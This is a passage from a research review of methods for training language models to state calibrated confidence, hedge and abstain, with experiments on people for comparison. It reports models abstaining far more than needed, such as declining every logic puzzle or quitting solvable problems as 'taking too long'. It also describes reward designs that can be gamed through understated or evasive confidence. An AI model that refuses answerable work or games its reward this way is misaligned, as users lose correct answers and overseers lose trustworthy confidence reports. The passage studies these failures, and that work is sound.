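The last two rows are the best evidence for separate training, because both accuracy and calibration got worse when the researchers removed only the separation. The comparison with RLCR is less clear, because RLCR was almost as well calibrated as DCPO. RLCR did lose four points of accuracy, but the correctness-only model lost three when the researchers simply asked it for its confidence. On three programming tests, RLCR averaged 48.2% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.19, and DCPO averaged 51.5% with an error of 0.18.

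The mixture of targets also matters. When the target was only the share of attempts that succeeded, the calibration error rose to 0.209, presumably because training didn't reward the model for distinguishing its good attempts from its bad ones. When the target was only the result of the individual attempt, accuracy fell by about two points.

Damani and colleagues also tried a form of separate training, in which they first trained a model for correctness and then applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, but its AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The order of training may explain the difference, since DCPO trains both parts at the same time. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) also trains them together, with the model stating its confidence first. It warns that training accuracy first and confidence afterwards can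 teach a model to improve its calibration by refusing or giving evasive answers.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR rewards a model for being confident in a right answer even if it reached that answer through bad reasoning. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) asks the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and subtracts a further penalty from RLCR's reward. When the answer is right, the penalty is the squared difference between the two ratings, so high confidence in the answer earns the full reward only if the model is equally confident in its reasoning. When the answer is wrong, the penalty is the square of the model's confidence in its reasoning.

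On mathematics, RL-ARC reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.40 for correctness-only training. On six sets of questions from other fields, the error was 0.16 for RL-ARC and 0.20 for RLCR. Accuracy on mathematics was 56.5% with RL-ARC, 56.9% with correctness-only training and 54.8% with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the differences between RL-ARC and RLCR on mathematics were much smaller: 0.01 in calibration error and 0.1 percentage points in accuracy.

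The extra penalties may help simply by lowering the model's stated confidence, rather than by improving its reasoning. No program checks whether the reasoning is sound, so the model can give its reasoning whatever rating earns the most reward. If each penalty has a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model earns the most, 0.20 on average, by stating 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. Stating the true 50% for the answer earns at most 0.19 on average. The reward is therefore slightly biased towards underconfidence, which would improve the calibration of any model that remained overconfident after RLCR.

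Lee and Lee tested each penalty alone, and the results fit this explanation. On questions from other fields, the penalty for wrong answers lowered the calibration error to 0.15, while the penalty for right answers left it at 0.21, about the same as RLCR. The penalty for right answers improved accuracy more, which suggests that the second rating does something besides lowering confidence.

### When the stated confidence hardly changes

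A model trained with a reward for honest confidence can still be overconfident. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a reward like RLCR's. After 437 training steps, average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy was between 69% and 81%. The researchers had barely tuned these runs, so the result shows only that the method doesn't always work easily.

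Part of the reason may be that the incentive is small. If a model states 92% for every answer and is right 76% of the time, switching to 76% would raise its reward by an average of 0.16², or about 0.03 points, per answer. At 92% confidence, a right answer earns about 1.84 points more than a wrong one, so the reward depends far more on whether the answer is right than on the stated confidence. Reinforcement learning also uses only the numbers a model tries, so a model that nearly always writes 90% or 95% gets little training signal about the reward for 70%.

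*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After the model answers, the method computes the probability that the model would state each confidence level from 0 to 100%. The loss is the average of the Brier scores for those levels, weighted by their probabilities. If the model is equally likely to write 80% or 20% and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34. Training can then shift probability from 80% to 20% directly, without having to sample both. The average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to its true chance of being right.

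ConfTuner reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. The method adjusts confidence in answers the model has already given, so it doesn't reward deliberate mistakes, but it also doesn't teach the model to find better answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes a related change to reinforcement learning that directly adjusts a numerical readout of confidence instead of relying on the number the model writes.

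Even when RLCR changes a model's confidence, it may leave the values bunched together. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined models trained on mathematics with RLCR or one of three related methods, and found that most of their confidence values were still high and usually given to one decimal place. Models trained with RLCR almost never gave a very low value. The paper's own method, CARE, was better overall at ranking answers, although RLCR had a lower calibration error on the kind of problems used in training.

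### Whether accurate confidence costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues say that RLCR matches the accuracy of correctness-only training, but Lee and Lee, like Ma and colleagues, say that it loses some accuracy. The table compares the two rewards on the tasks the models were trained on. It includes Wu and colleagues' reward because that reward is the same as RLCR's.

| Source | Model | Task | Correctness-only | RLCR |
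|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 39.5% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
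| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 51.4% | 48.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |

RLCR usually leads to some loss of accuracy, but the size of the loss varies a great deal. Lee and Lee found a loss of 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and Ma and colleagues found 3.9 points for the same model on a different selection of problems. The gains in the first two rows may be luck, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and BeyondAIME 100. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found a larger loss on HotpotQA than Damani and colleagues did. Averaged over three models, correctness-only training raised accuracy by 32% relative to the starting model, while RLCR raised it by 21%.

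RLCR's formula suggests that it should reduce accuracy most on hard problems. A model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being correct gets an expected reward of *p*². Raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, while a correctness-only reward adds 0.10 in both cases. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less on problems where the model is weak. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, RLCR lost almost no accuracy on MATH-500, where accuracy was about 90%, but on AIME 2024 it reached only 33%, compared with 40% to 43% for the correctness-only model. Wu and colleagues' results on BeyondAIME are a counterexample, because their model lost no accuracy there even though accuracy was below 40%.

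Details of the training algorithm may matter as much as the reward. Standard GRPO divides the differences in reward between attempts by their standard deviation. If all the attempts at a question are right and differ only in stating 90% or 95% confidence, they earn 0.990 and 0.9975. The division gives this trivial difference as much weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) leaves the division out because it can make training on the Brier score unstable. Damani and colleagues also left it out. Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with the division, which could help explain why RLCR did worse in their experiments.

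Better designs seem able to avoid most of the loss of accuracy. DCPO matched correctness-only training on mathematics and programming, and RL-ARC lost less than half a point on both Qwen models. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains models to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its method matched or exceeded the accuracy of GRPO on mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so accuracy can be preserved without separating it from calibration in training.

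In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that Qwen3-8B lists several answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a list of three contained 0.77 right answers on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the model's top answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On programming tasks, the top answer was right more often, 48% of the time compared with 27%.

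All the models in these training experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most have eight billion or fewer. A larger model might have better information about its own mistakes, which would make accurate confidence easier to learn, but it might also learn more quickly to exploit a badly designed reward that favors wrong answers.

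## Whether calibration learned on one task carries over to others

On the feedback view, weather forecasters' good calibration should extend little beyond weather, because they don't learn from their results how often they are right on other subjects. On the incentive view, people who exaggerate because they are rewarded for it should become honest about any subject, including those they have never practised, once honesty is rewarded.

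Rewarding a model for accurate confidence might teach it how reliable its answers are on the training questions, or it might teach it to report information it already had about whether an answer is likely to be right. Only the second should help much on unfamiliar questions.

Lower overconfidence on a new task is weak evidence that a skill has carried over, because someone who has only learned to state less confidence than they feel will also improve on any new task where they would have been overconfident. Better discrimination is stronger evidence, and so is good calibration on several new tasks of differing difficulty.

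### What carries over in people

In 1985 Gideon Keren reported that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. The feedback view predicts this result, which counts against the idea that meteorology attracts well-calibrated people. The result is a weaker test of the incentive view, which predicts honest reports only where they are rewarded, because general-knowledge quizzes usually don't reward them.

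Other results suggest some carry-over. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, for example, made modest gains on related tasks. *Components of probability judgment accuracy* compared people's answers to general-knowledge questions with their predictions of basketball games. People were more overconfident on general knowledge, but individuals were substantially consistent across the two tasks. They may therefore have stable habits in using probabilities, though the consistency doesn't show that practice on one task improves the other.

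In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) tested whether teaching people about a subject also improves their calibration. They showed 84 students with little knowledge of art history 100 slides of artworks, half of them easy and half hard. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, mostly about avoiding extreme probabilities. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on the four periods involved, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides.

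| Training | Hard slides: accuracy | Overconfidence (points) | Easy slides: accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 56% → 58% | 18.8 → 10.6 | 73% → 75% | 4.2 → −2.2 |
| Art-history lecture | 57% → 71% | 17.6 → 18.4 | 74% → 81% | 4.1 → 11.2 |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 18.8 → 16.8 | 75% → 79% | 4.9 → 2.3 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved accuracy and discrimination but not calibration, and it made overconfidence much worse on the easy slides. This happened because average confidence (accuracy plus overconfidence) rose by about 15 points on both sets of slides, while accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard ones and only 7 on the easy ones. The students knew they had learned something but not how much it helped with each kind of slide.

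This is hard to explain on the difficulty view, which predicts that overconfidence on the easy slides should have fallen as accuracy rose. It also suggests one reason professions differ in calibration. Stone and Opel note that medical training mostly teaches the subject and little about how to turn knowledge into probabilities, whereas meteorologists are trained in both.

The students who received calibration feedback seem to have learned a simple rule of avoiding extreme confidence. They rarely used 0% or 100% afterwards, and they ended up slightly underconfident on the easy slides. They improved significantly more than the untrained group only on the hard slides. The experiment tested whether knowledge and calibration improve together within art history, so it did not test whether calibration carries over to a new subject.

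The best human evidence that calibration learned on one task carries over to others comes from *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019). Over eight sessions, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. One group earned points according to a proper scoring rule equivalent to the Brier score, and the other earned points for the difficulty level they reached. In a final session without feedback, the first group had better confidence scores than before training, both on brightness and on a memory task they had not trained on, while the other group's scores fell.

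But people simply giving higher ratings could explain much of this. The scoring rule treated a rating of 2 as a 33% chance of being right and a rating of 3 as 67%. The researchers adjusted most of the tasks, including part of the memory test, so that people were right about 75% of the time. Someone who is right that often has a Brier score of 0.36 if they always answer 2, but 0.19 if they always answer 3. Switching from 2 to 3 would work equally well on the brightness and memory tasks, and the trained group's average confidence did rise. For discrimination alone, the evidence of carry-over to the memory task was inconclusive.

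Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalyzed the data and found that confidence had jumped within the first five trials of the first training session. Participants had not yet seen any scores from that session, because they got scores only after every 27 trials. But they had just read new instructions, done some practice trials with feedback, and learned that accurate confidence would earn points. The trained group's discrimination improved no more than the other group's between the first and last training sessions.

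Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with 18 new people, who could earn rewards from the first session and received consistent instructions about the scale. Their discrimination did not improve. The sample was small, and the comparison group came from the original study. Still, the abrupt change fits the incentive view better than gradual learning from practice, although a clearer explanation of the scale could have had the same effect.

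### What models learn about their own accuracy

Researchers can study confidence more closely in models, because they can measure what it tracks on each question. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the original model gave to the right option, then trained a copy of the model, with a small added readout, to predict that probability.

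The models were tested on whole topics left out of their training. A model trained on 18 medical topics, for example, answered questions on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. Before training, the confidence percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73. Part of that gain may come from the change in format, because the trained models gave their confidence through the readout instead of writing it.

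The model's trained confidence followed its accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed its consistency on other questions. Consistency here means how strongly the model favored one option over the others, whether or not that option was right.

Suppose a model has to pick the capital of Australia from four cities. It gives Sydney a probability of 97% and each of the others, including Canberra, 1%. Its accuracy on this question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88 on the researchers' scale, where 0 means that all the options are equally likely and 1 means that the model always gives the same answer. If the model had favored Canberra just as strongly, its accuracy would have been 97% and its consistency still 0.88. Confidence based on consistency would therefore be equally high for both answers. It helps identify guesses, because a guessing model spreads its probability over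 several options, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

Qwen3.5-9B, one of the ten models, shows the pattern clearly. On the medical test topics, its trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it badly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test was fairly familiar, because it used multiplication by a single digit and the training had included addition with a single digit and multiplication by two digits. When models trained on arithmetic were given questions on medicine or academic subjects, their confidence again followed consistency.

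Models learned to use consistency early in training, and later learned how accurate they were on particular questions. Yax and colleagues compare the later stage to an outside observer who has watched the model answer and knows which topics it is bad at. This is the kind of knowledge a forecaster acquires under the feedback view and, as expected under that view, it did not carry over to other subjects. The use of consistency did carry over, which suggests that training also taught the models to report something they already had.

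The experiment covers only direct answers to multiple-choice questions. A model that reasons first might catch some of its regular mistakes.

A model can use the consistency of its answers to be well calibrated on average, if it learns how often its consistent answers are right. But that rate may vary by subject. Suppose 90% of the model's consistent answers are right in medicine but only 60% in law. If it learns from medical questions to state 90% confidence in consistent answers, it will be overconfident by 30 percentage points on such answers in law.

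### Tests on unfamiliar subjects

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, deliberately based their training on consistency. They asked each model the same question ten times and counted how often its most common answer came up. They then calculated how often answers that consistent were right, and trained the model to state that figure. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that they trained on three sets of questions and tested on six.

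| Questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *In training:* academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| *Not in training:* common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

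Discrimination improved on all three unfamiliar sets, so more than a uniform shift in confidence carried over. But the gains were much smaller than on the training subjects, and calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. Perhaps this is because people's misconceptions are common in training text, so a model may repeat them consistently. Or training may have lowered the model's confidence everywhere, which would help most where the original error was large and do harm where it was small. The first explanation implies that the model was overconfident on TruthfulQA after training and the second that it was underconfident, but calibration error doesn't distinguish the two.

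Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to state its raw consistency, without converting it into a rate of right answers. On the training subjects, discrimination was about the same, but the calibration error was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. So the model needs training on questions with known answers to learn how often it is right at a given level of consistency, and that rate may differ in a new subject.

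Even within one subject, calibration learned on one form of question did not carry over to another. When the researchers trained a model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right, its confidence ratings for single answers did not improve, and training on single ratings did not improve the comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with a simple incentive view, because a model that had learned to report how likely it is to be right should do so in both forms. Training on both together worked better, and reduced GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error to 0.15 in both medicine and law. With Llama 3.1 70B, the combined training improved the ratings on unfamiliar subjects but made the comparisons slightly worse.

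Other studies also find that calibration partly carries over, but they differ on which aspects do. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, supervised training on confidence reduced calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.66 to 0.61. This pattern is consistent with the model having mostly learned to state lower confidence. RLCR improved both measures outside its training tasks, but *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* found that RLCR's advantage over a rival method in calibration error disappeared on such tasks.

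Later training can also undo calibration. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning models on other tasks. In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points, presumably on a scale of 0 to 100, and a method designed to limit forgetting still raised it by 9.1. Later training can also make a separate confidence estimator less reliable. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) trained estimators on a base model's attempts at questions, then applied them after reinforcement learning had trained the model as an agent that works in several steps. Existing methods did poorly, mainly because the reinforcement learning had changed the internal activity the estimators relied on.

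The gap is bigger for long tasks. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), RLCR and related methods train confidence in a single output, and none of them targets an agent's chance of completing a long task. A model might accurately estimate its chance of success at each step and still misjudge its chance of finishing the task. If a task needs 20 independent steps and each has a 97% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 54%.

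### From confidence to decisions

Calibration is of little use unless it affects what people or models do. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports two experiments in which people predicted their own performance and received feedback. They became better calibrated and made better decisions about when to set reminders. Predicting without feedback did not significantly reduce bias. Earlier studies had found that such feedback had little effect on behavior.

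For a model, the comparable decision is whether to answer or abstain under a stated scoring rule. Moon tested this with the 12 versions of small open models mentioned earlier, which come from three stages of post-training. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a given threshold. The models answered 500 short factual questions at several thresholds, with and without an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

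Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model abstain more. With the line, as described earlier, the abstention rate hardly changed, falling by 0.8 percentage points, and without it the rate fell by 5.5 points. A ceiling could partly explain the first result, since the models already abstained 93% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, but it can't explain the second. In eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters, the change with the line ranged from −0.6 to +4.8 points.

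The models might have ignored the threshold because they lacked an accurate estimate of their chances of being right. To check, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its use of the supplied probability did not carry over to ordinary questions, where its abstention rose by only about 3 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

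Larger models respond somewhat more to a stated confidence threshold. Moon notes that in Kalai and colleagues' tests, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found more abstention at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept giving wrong answers when the stated penalty for an error was much larger than the reward for a correct answer.

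These results don't refute the incentive view, because a penalty stated in a prompt will affect a model's behavior only if training has taught the model to respond to such text. Moon tried to teach this to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. At 0.3, a lower threshold that it had not seen in training, it should have answered more than 31% but answered 17%.

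A second version, trained at four thresholds, did better. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 it scored higher than a model that never answers. But this behavior depended on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. The first training method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than a model that never answers at the unseen threshold of 0.75, though Moon ran this only once. Moon also cites 2025 work by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which one model trained for many penalties responded weakly to them, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well.

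The alternative is to let a program decide whether to release the model's answer. Moon's program used questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a probability of being right, and released an answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. On average, it released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, of which 71% were right; 17% at 0.75, of which 82% were right; and 4% at 0.9, of which 89% were right. At 0.5, the program clearly scored higher than the models did with the "I abstain" line. At the higher thresholds, the difference was small or uncertain.

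Those figures come from a conversion fitted and tested on the same set of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the program released 29% of answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than never answering. The conversion was too cautious when fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still scored higher than the "I abstain" line.

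## How far to correct: hedging, abstention and what users reward

A model or program that withholds doubtful answers can withhold too many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions but declines them all, it scores 0. Answering them all would earn it an expected 40 points, from 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A test that counts only false answers would hide this loss, because the under-assertive model would get a perfect score.

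If a wrong answer instead loses 9 points, answering those questions would score 70 − 30 × 9 = −200, so the model is right to decline them.

### Why one level of caution cannot suit every use

If a wrong answer loses λ points, the penalty rule described earlier sets the confidence threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives thresholds of 50% and 99%.

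This invented example shows the effect of a confidence threshold that doesn't suit the task. Suppose a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and its confidence matches them exactly. The table gives its expected score per 100 questions on a trivia quiz, with 1 point deducted per error, and on medical questions, with 9 deducted.

| The model answers | Trivia (penalty 1) | Medicine (penalty 9) |
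|---|---|---|
| when its chance is above 50% | 25 | −75 |
| when its chance is above 90% | 9 | 5 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

The cautious model gives up nearly two-thirds of the available points on trivia, and the bold one does great harm in medicine. Too much caution can never push this model's score below 0, but the loss from too little grows with the penalty, so a developer who doesn't know what is at stake has a reason to lean towards caution.

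The argument assumes that declining to answer does no harm, which isn't always true, even in medicine. Someone who has to decide tonight whether to go to hospital may be worse off with no answer. If the penalty is 2 points for declining and 9 for an error, the threshold for answering falls from 90% to 70%.

### Training a model with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses this penalty rule as the training reward. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for each value of λ, using the two hardest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems. They then tested each copy on 2,538 other problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The last two columns below are calculated from their results, in points per 100 questions.

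| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the penalty to 10 prevented more wrong answers but lost about seven right answers for each one, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

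The reported error rates are slightly too high, because between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the official solution only in notation. The researchers also chose the best version of each model using the same problems they report results on, which makes all of the models look slightly better than they are.

The rate of abstention depends on more than the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, an even smaller model, on multiple-choice medical questions. Without a penalty, it was right only half the time. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it declined 99.6% of the questions, while the mathematics model had declined only a third of its problems at the same penalty. Declining so often may well have been the best policy, because the threshold for answering was 91% and none of the medical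 models was that accurate even on the questions it answered.

Training one model per penalty is awkward for a developer whose users have different needs. Stating the penalty in the prompt would be simpler, but Moon found that models respond weakly to such statements. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,273 medical questions with "I don't know" as one of the options. None ever chose it, even when the stated penalty was 100. On harder, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 5% with no stated penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100.

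Training one model on many penalties, each stated in the prompt, helped only a little. Its abstention rate on mathematics changed by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model can ignore the stated penalty and still do fairly well by treating every penalty as the average one, and training seems to have produced roughly that behavior.

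Another option is to train a model to state accurate confidence and let a program apply the threshold. The researchers compared their method with a version of RLCR used this way. The two scored about the same when the penalty for errors was zero, and the separately trained models scored higher at every other penalty. RLCR is still more practical in that one model can serve every threshold.

### When abstention training overshoots

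The clearest case of overcorrection comes from logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 3% or fewer wrong, but with a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

This was a failure of training, not a sensible response to a harsh penalty. Even with a penalty of 20 per error, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned about 56 points per 100 puzzles, while the copy that declined everything earned none.

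The likely cause is that reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts. Early in training, the model makes so many mistakes that "I don't know" is the better choice for most puzzles. If it then declines on every attempt, all the attempts earn 0 and training has no better attempt to reinforce. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 nearly got stuck this way too. About a quarter of the way through training, it was declining 97% of the easier puzzles, but by the end it declined only 10%.

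Other methods have also overshot. Wu and colleagues' model declined to answer too often even when the stated threshold was zero, and one of Moon's trained models answered no questions at a threshold of 0.9.

It is harder to say whether the mathematics model trained with a penalty of 10 was too cautious. There were 878 problems that it usually declined, and the model trained without a penalty got 75% of them right. Users would certainly notice the loss of those correct answers. But at 10 points lost per error, answering all 878 with 25% wrong would have scored far below zero. The model's caution suited the penalty used in its training, but it would be excessive for a student checking homework.

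An average can also hide needless abstentions on individual problems. On one logic puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right every time, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined on 72% of its attempts. In one of those attempts, it followed the same reasoning as the successful model but stopped just short of the solution. The researchers read 44 abstentions. The model cited time or effort in 59% of them, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and described the problem as too hard in only 23%. So training with the penalty may partly teach a model to stop working early rather than to recognize when it can't find the answer.

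One way to recover some of these answers is to put each question to the most cautious copy first and pass it to a bolder copy whenever the cautious one declines to answer. On mathematics, a chain of four copies got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 did almost as well alone, with 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong.

Developers who want to avoid overcorrecting can choose a mild penalty, as several groups have done. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, the 2026 method TruthRL uses a fixed reward equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, and another group tried rewards equivalent to thresholds between about 3% and 65%. None of these thresholds would be high enough for the medical uses that people often cite as the reason for teaching models to abstain.

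### Hedges that match the model's uncertainty

A hedged answer tells the reader what the model does know, which abstention would withhold, and lets the reader decide whether to rely on it. Someone can use a "likely" answer in a pub quiz but check it before taking a medicine. A single model could therefore serve people who need very different levels of confidence before they act, provided that its hedges match its real uncertainty and people interpret them as intended.

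Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train models to do the first of these using Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They ask a model the same question ten times and choose a hedge for each answer based on the share of the other answers compatible with it. An answer compatible with 55% to 70% of the others is labelled "likely", one with 80% to 90% "very likely", and one with more than 90% "certain". Another language model works the hedge into the sentence, and they train the original model on the rewritten answers with ordinary fine-tuning. The method does not require knowing the correct answers, and the trained model produces its hedge in a single reply.

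The researchers measured how closely the firmness of a model's answers matched its consistency, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because the measure weights every level of consistency equally. Before training, OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52, or 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training on 5,654 questions about fairly obscure subjects, it scored 0.78. It scored almost as well on two other sets of trivia questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

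Like the consistency-based training described earlier, this method can't flag mistakes that the model makes every time. Some of the trained model's answers are also confusing. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. Elsley was the model's best guess and the hedge was accurate, but a reader could easily take the reply as a denial. "I don't know" would be clearer when even the best guess is improbable.

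Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use questions with known answers to address the gap between consistency and truth. Their program estimates how confident a finished reply sounds, adjusts that estimate based on how often such replies have been right, and has a language model rewrite the reply with a suitable hedge. This improved calibration by up to 58% across models from five families, on questions similar to those used for the adjustment. But language models judged how confident each reply sounded, so the result doesn't show how people would read the hedges.

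### How people respond to hedges

People interpret the same hedge differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

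They relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. When GPT-4o used strong wording on a separate multiple-choice test, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and about 15% to 16% in the other three languages.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but participants were also significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. They seem to have treated the hedges as ordinary politeness, so the extra hedging may not make Japanese users safer. A developer who adjusted a model's hedges to suit English speakers would therefore misjudge their effect in Japanese. For hedged and moderately worded answers, reliance in French and German did not differ significantly from reliance in English.

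The models in this study date from 2024. Newer ones may word their answers differently, but the way people interpret Japanese hedges is less likely to have changed.

The geography experiment tested whether people notice hedges, but it couldn't show whether hedges help them catch mistakes, because the participants never saw an answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks one from 24 similar-looking pieces, then reports what it did. The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in the UK, who said whether they would accept each move or step in. Each person saw one of five versions (41 to 43 people per version). The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

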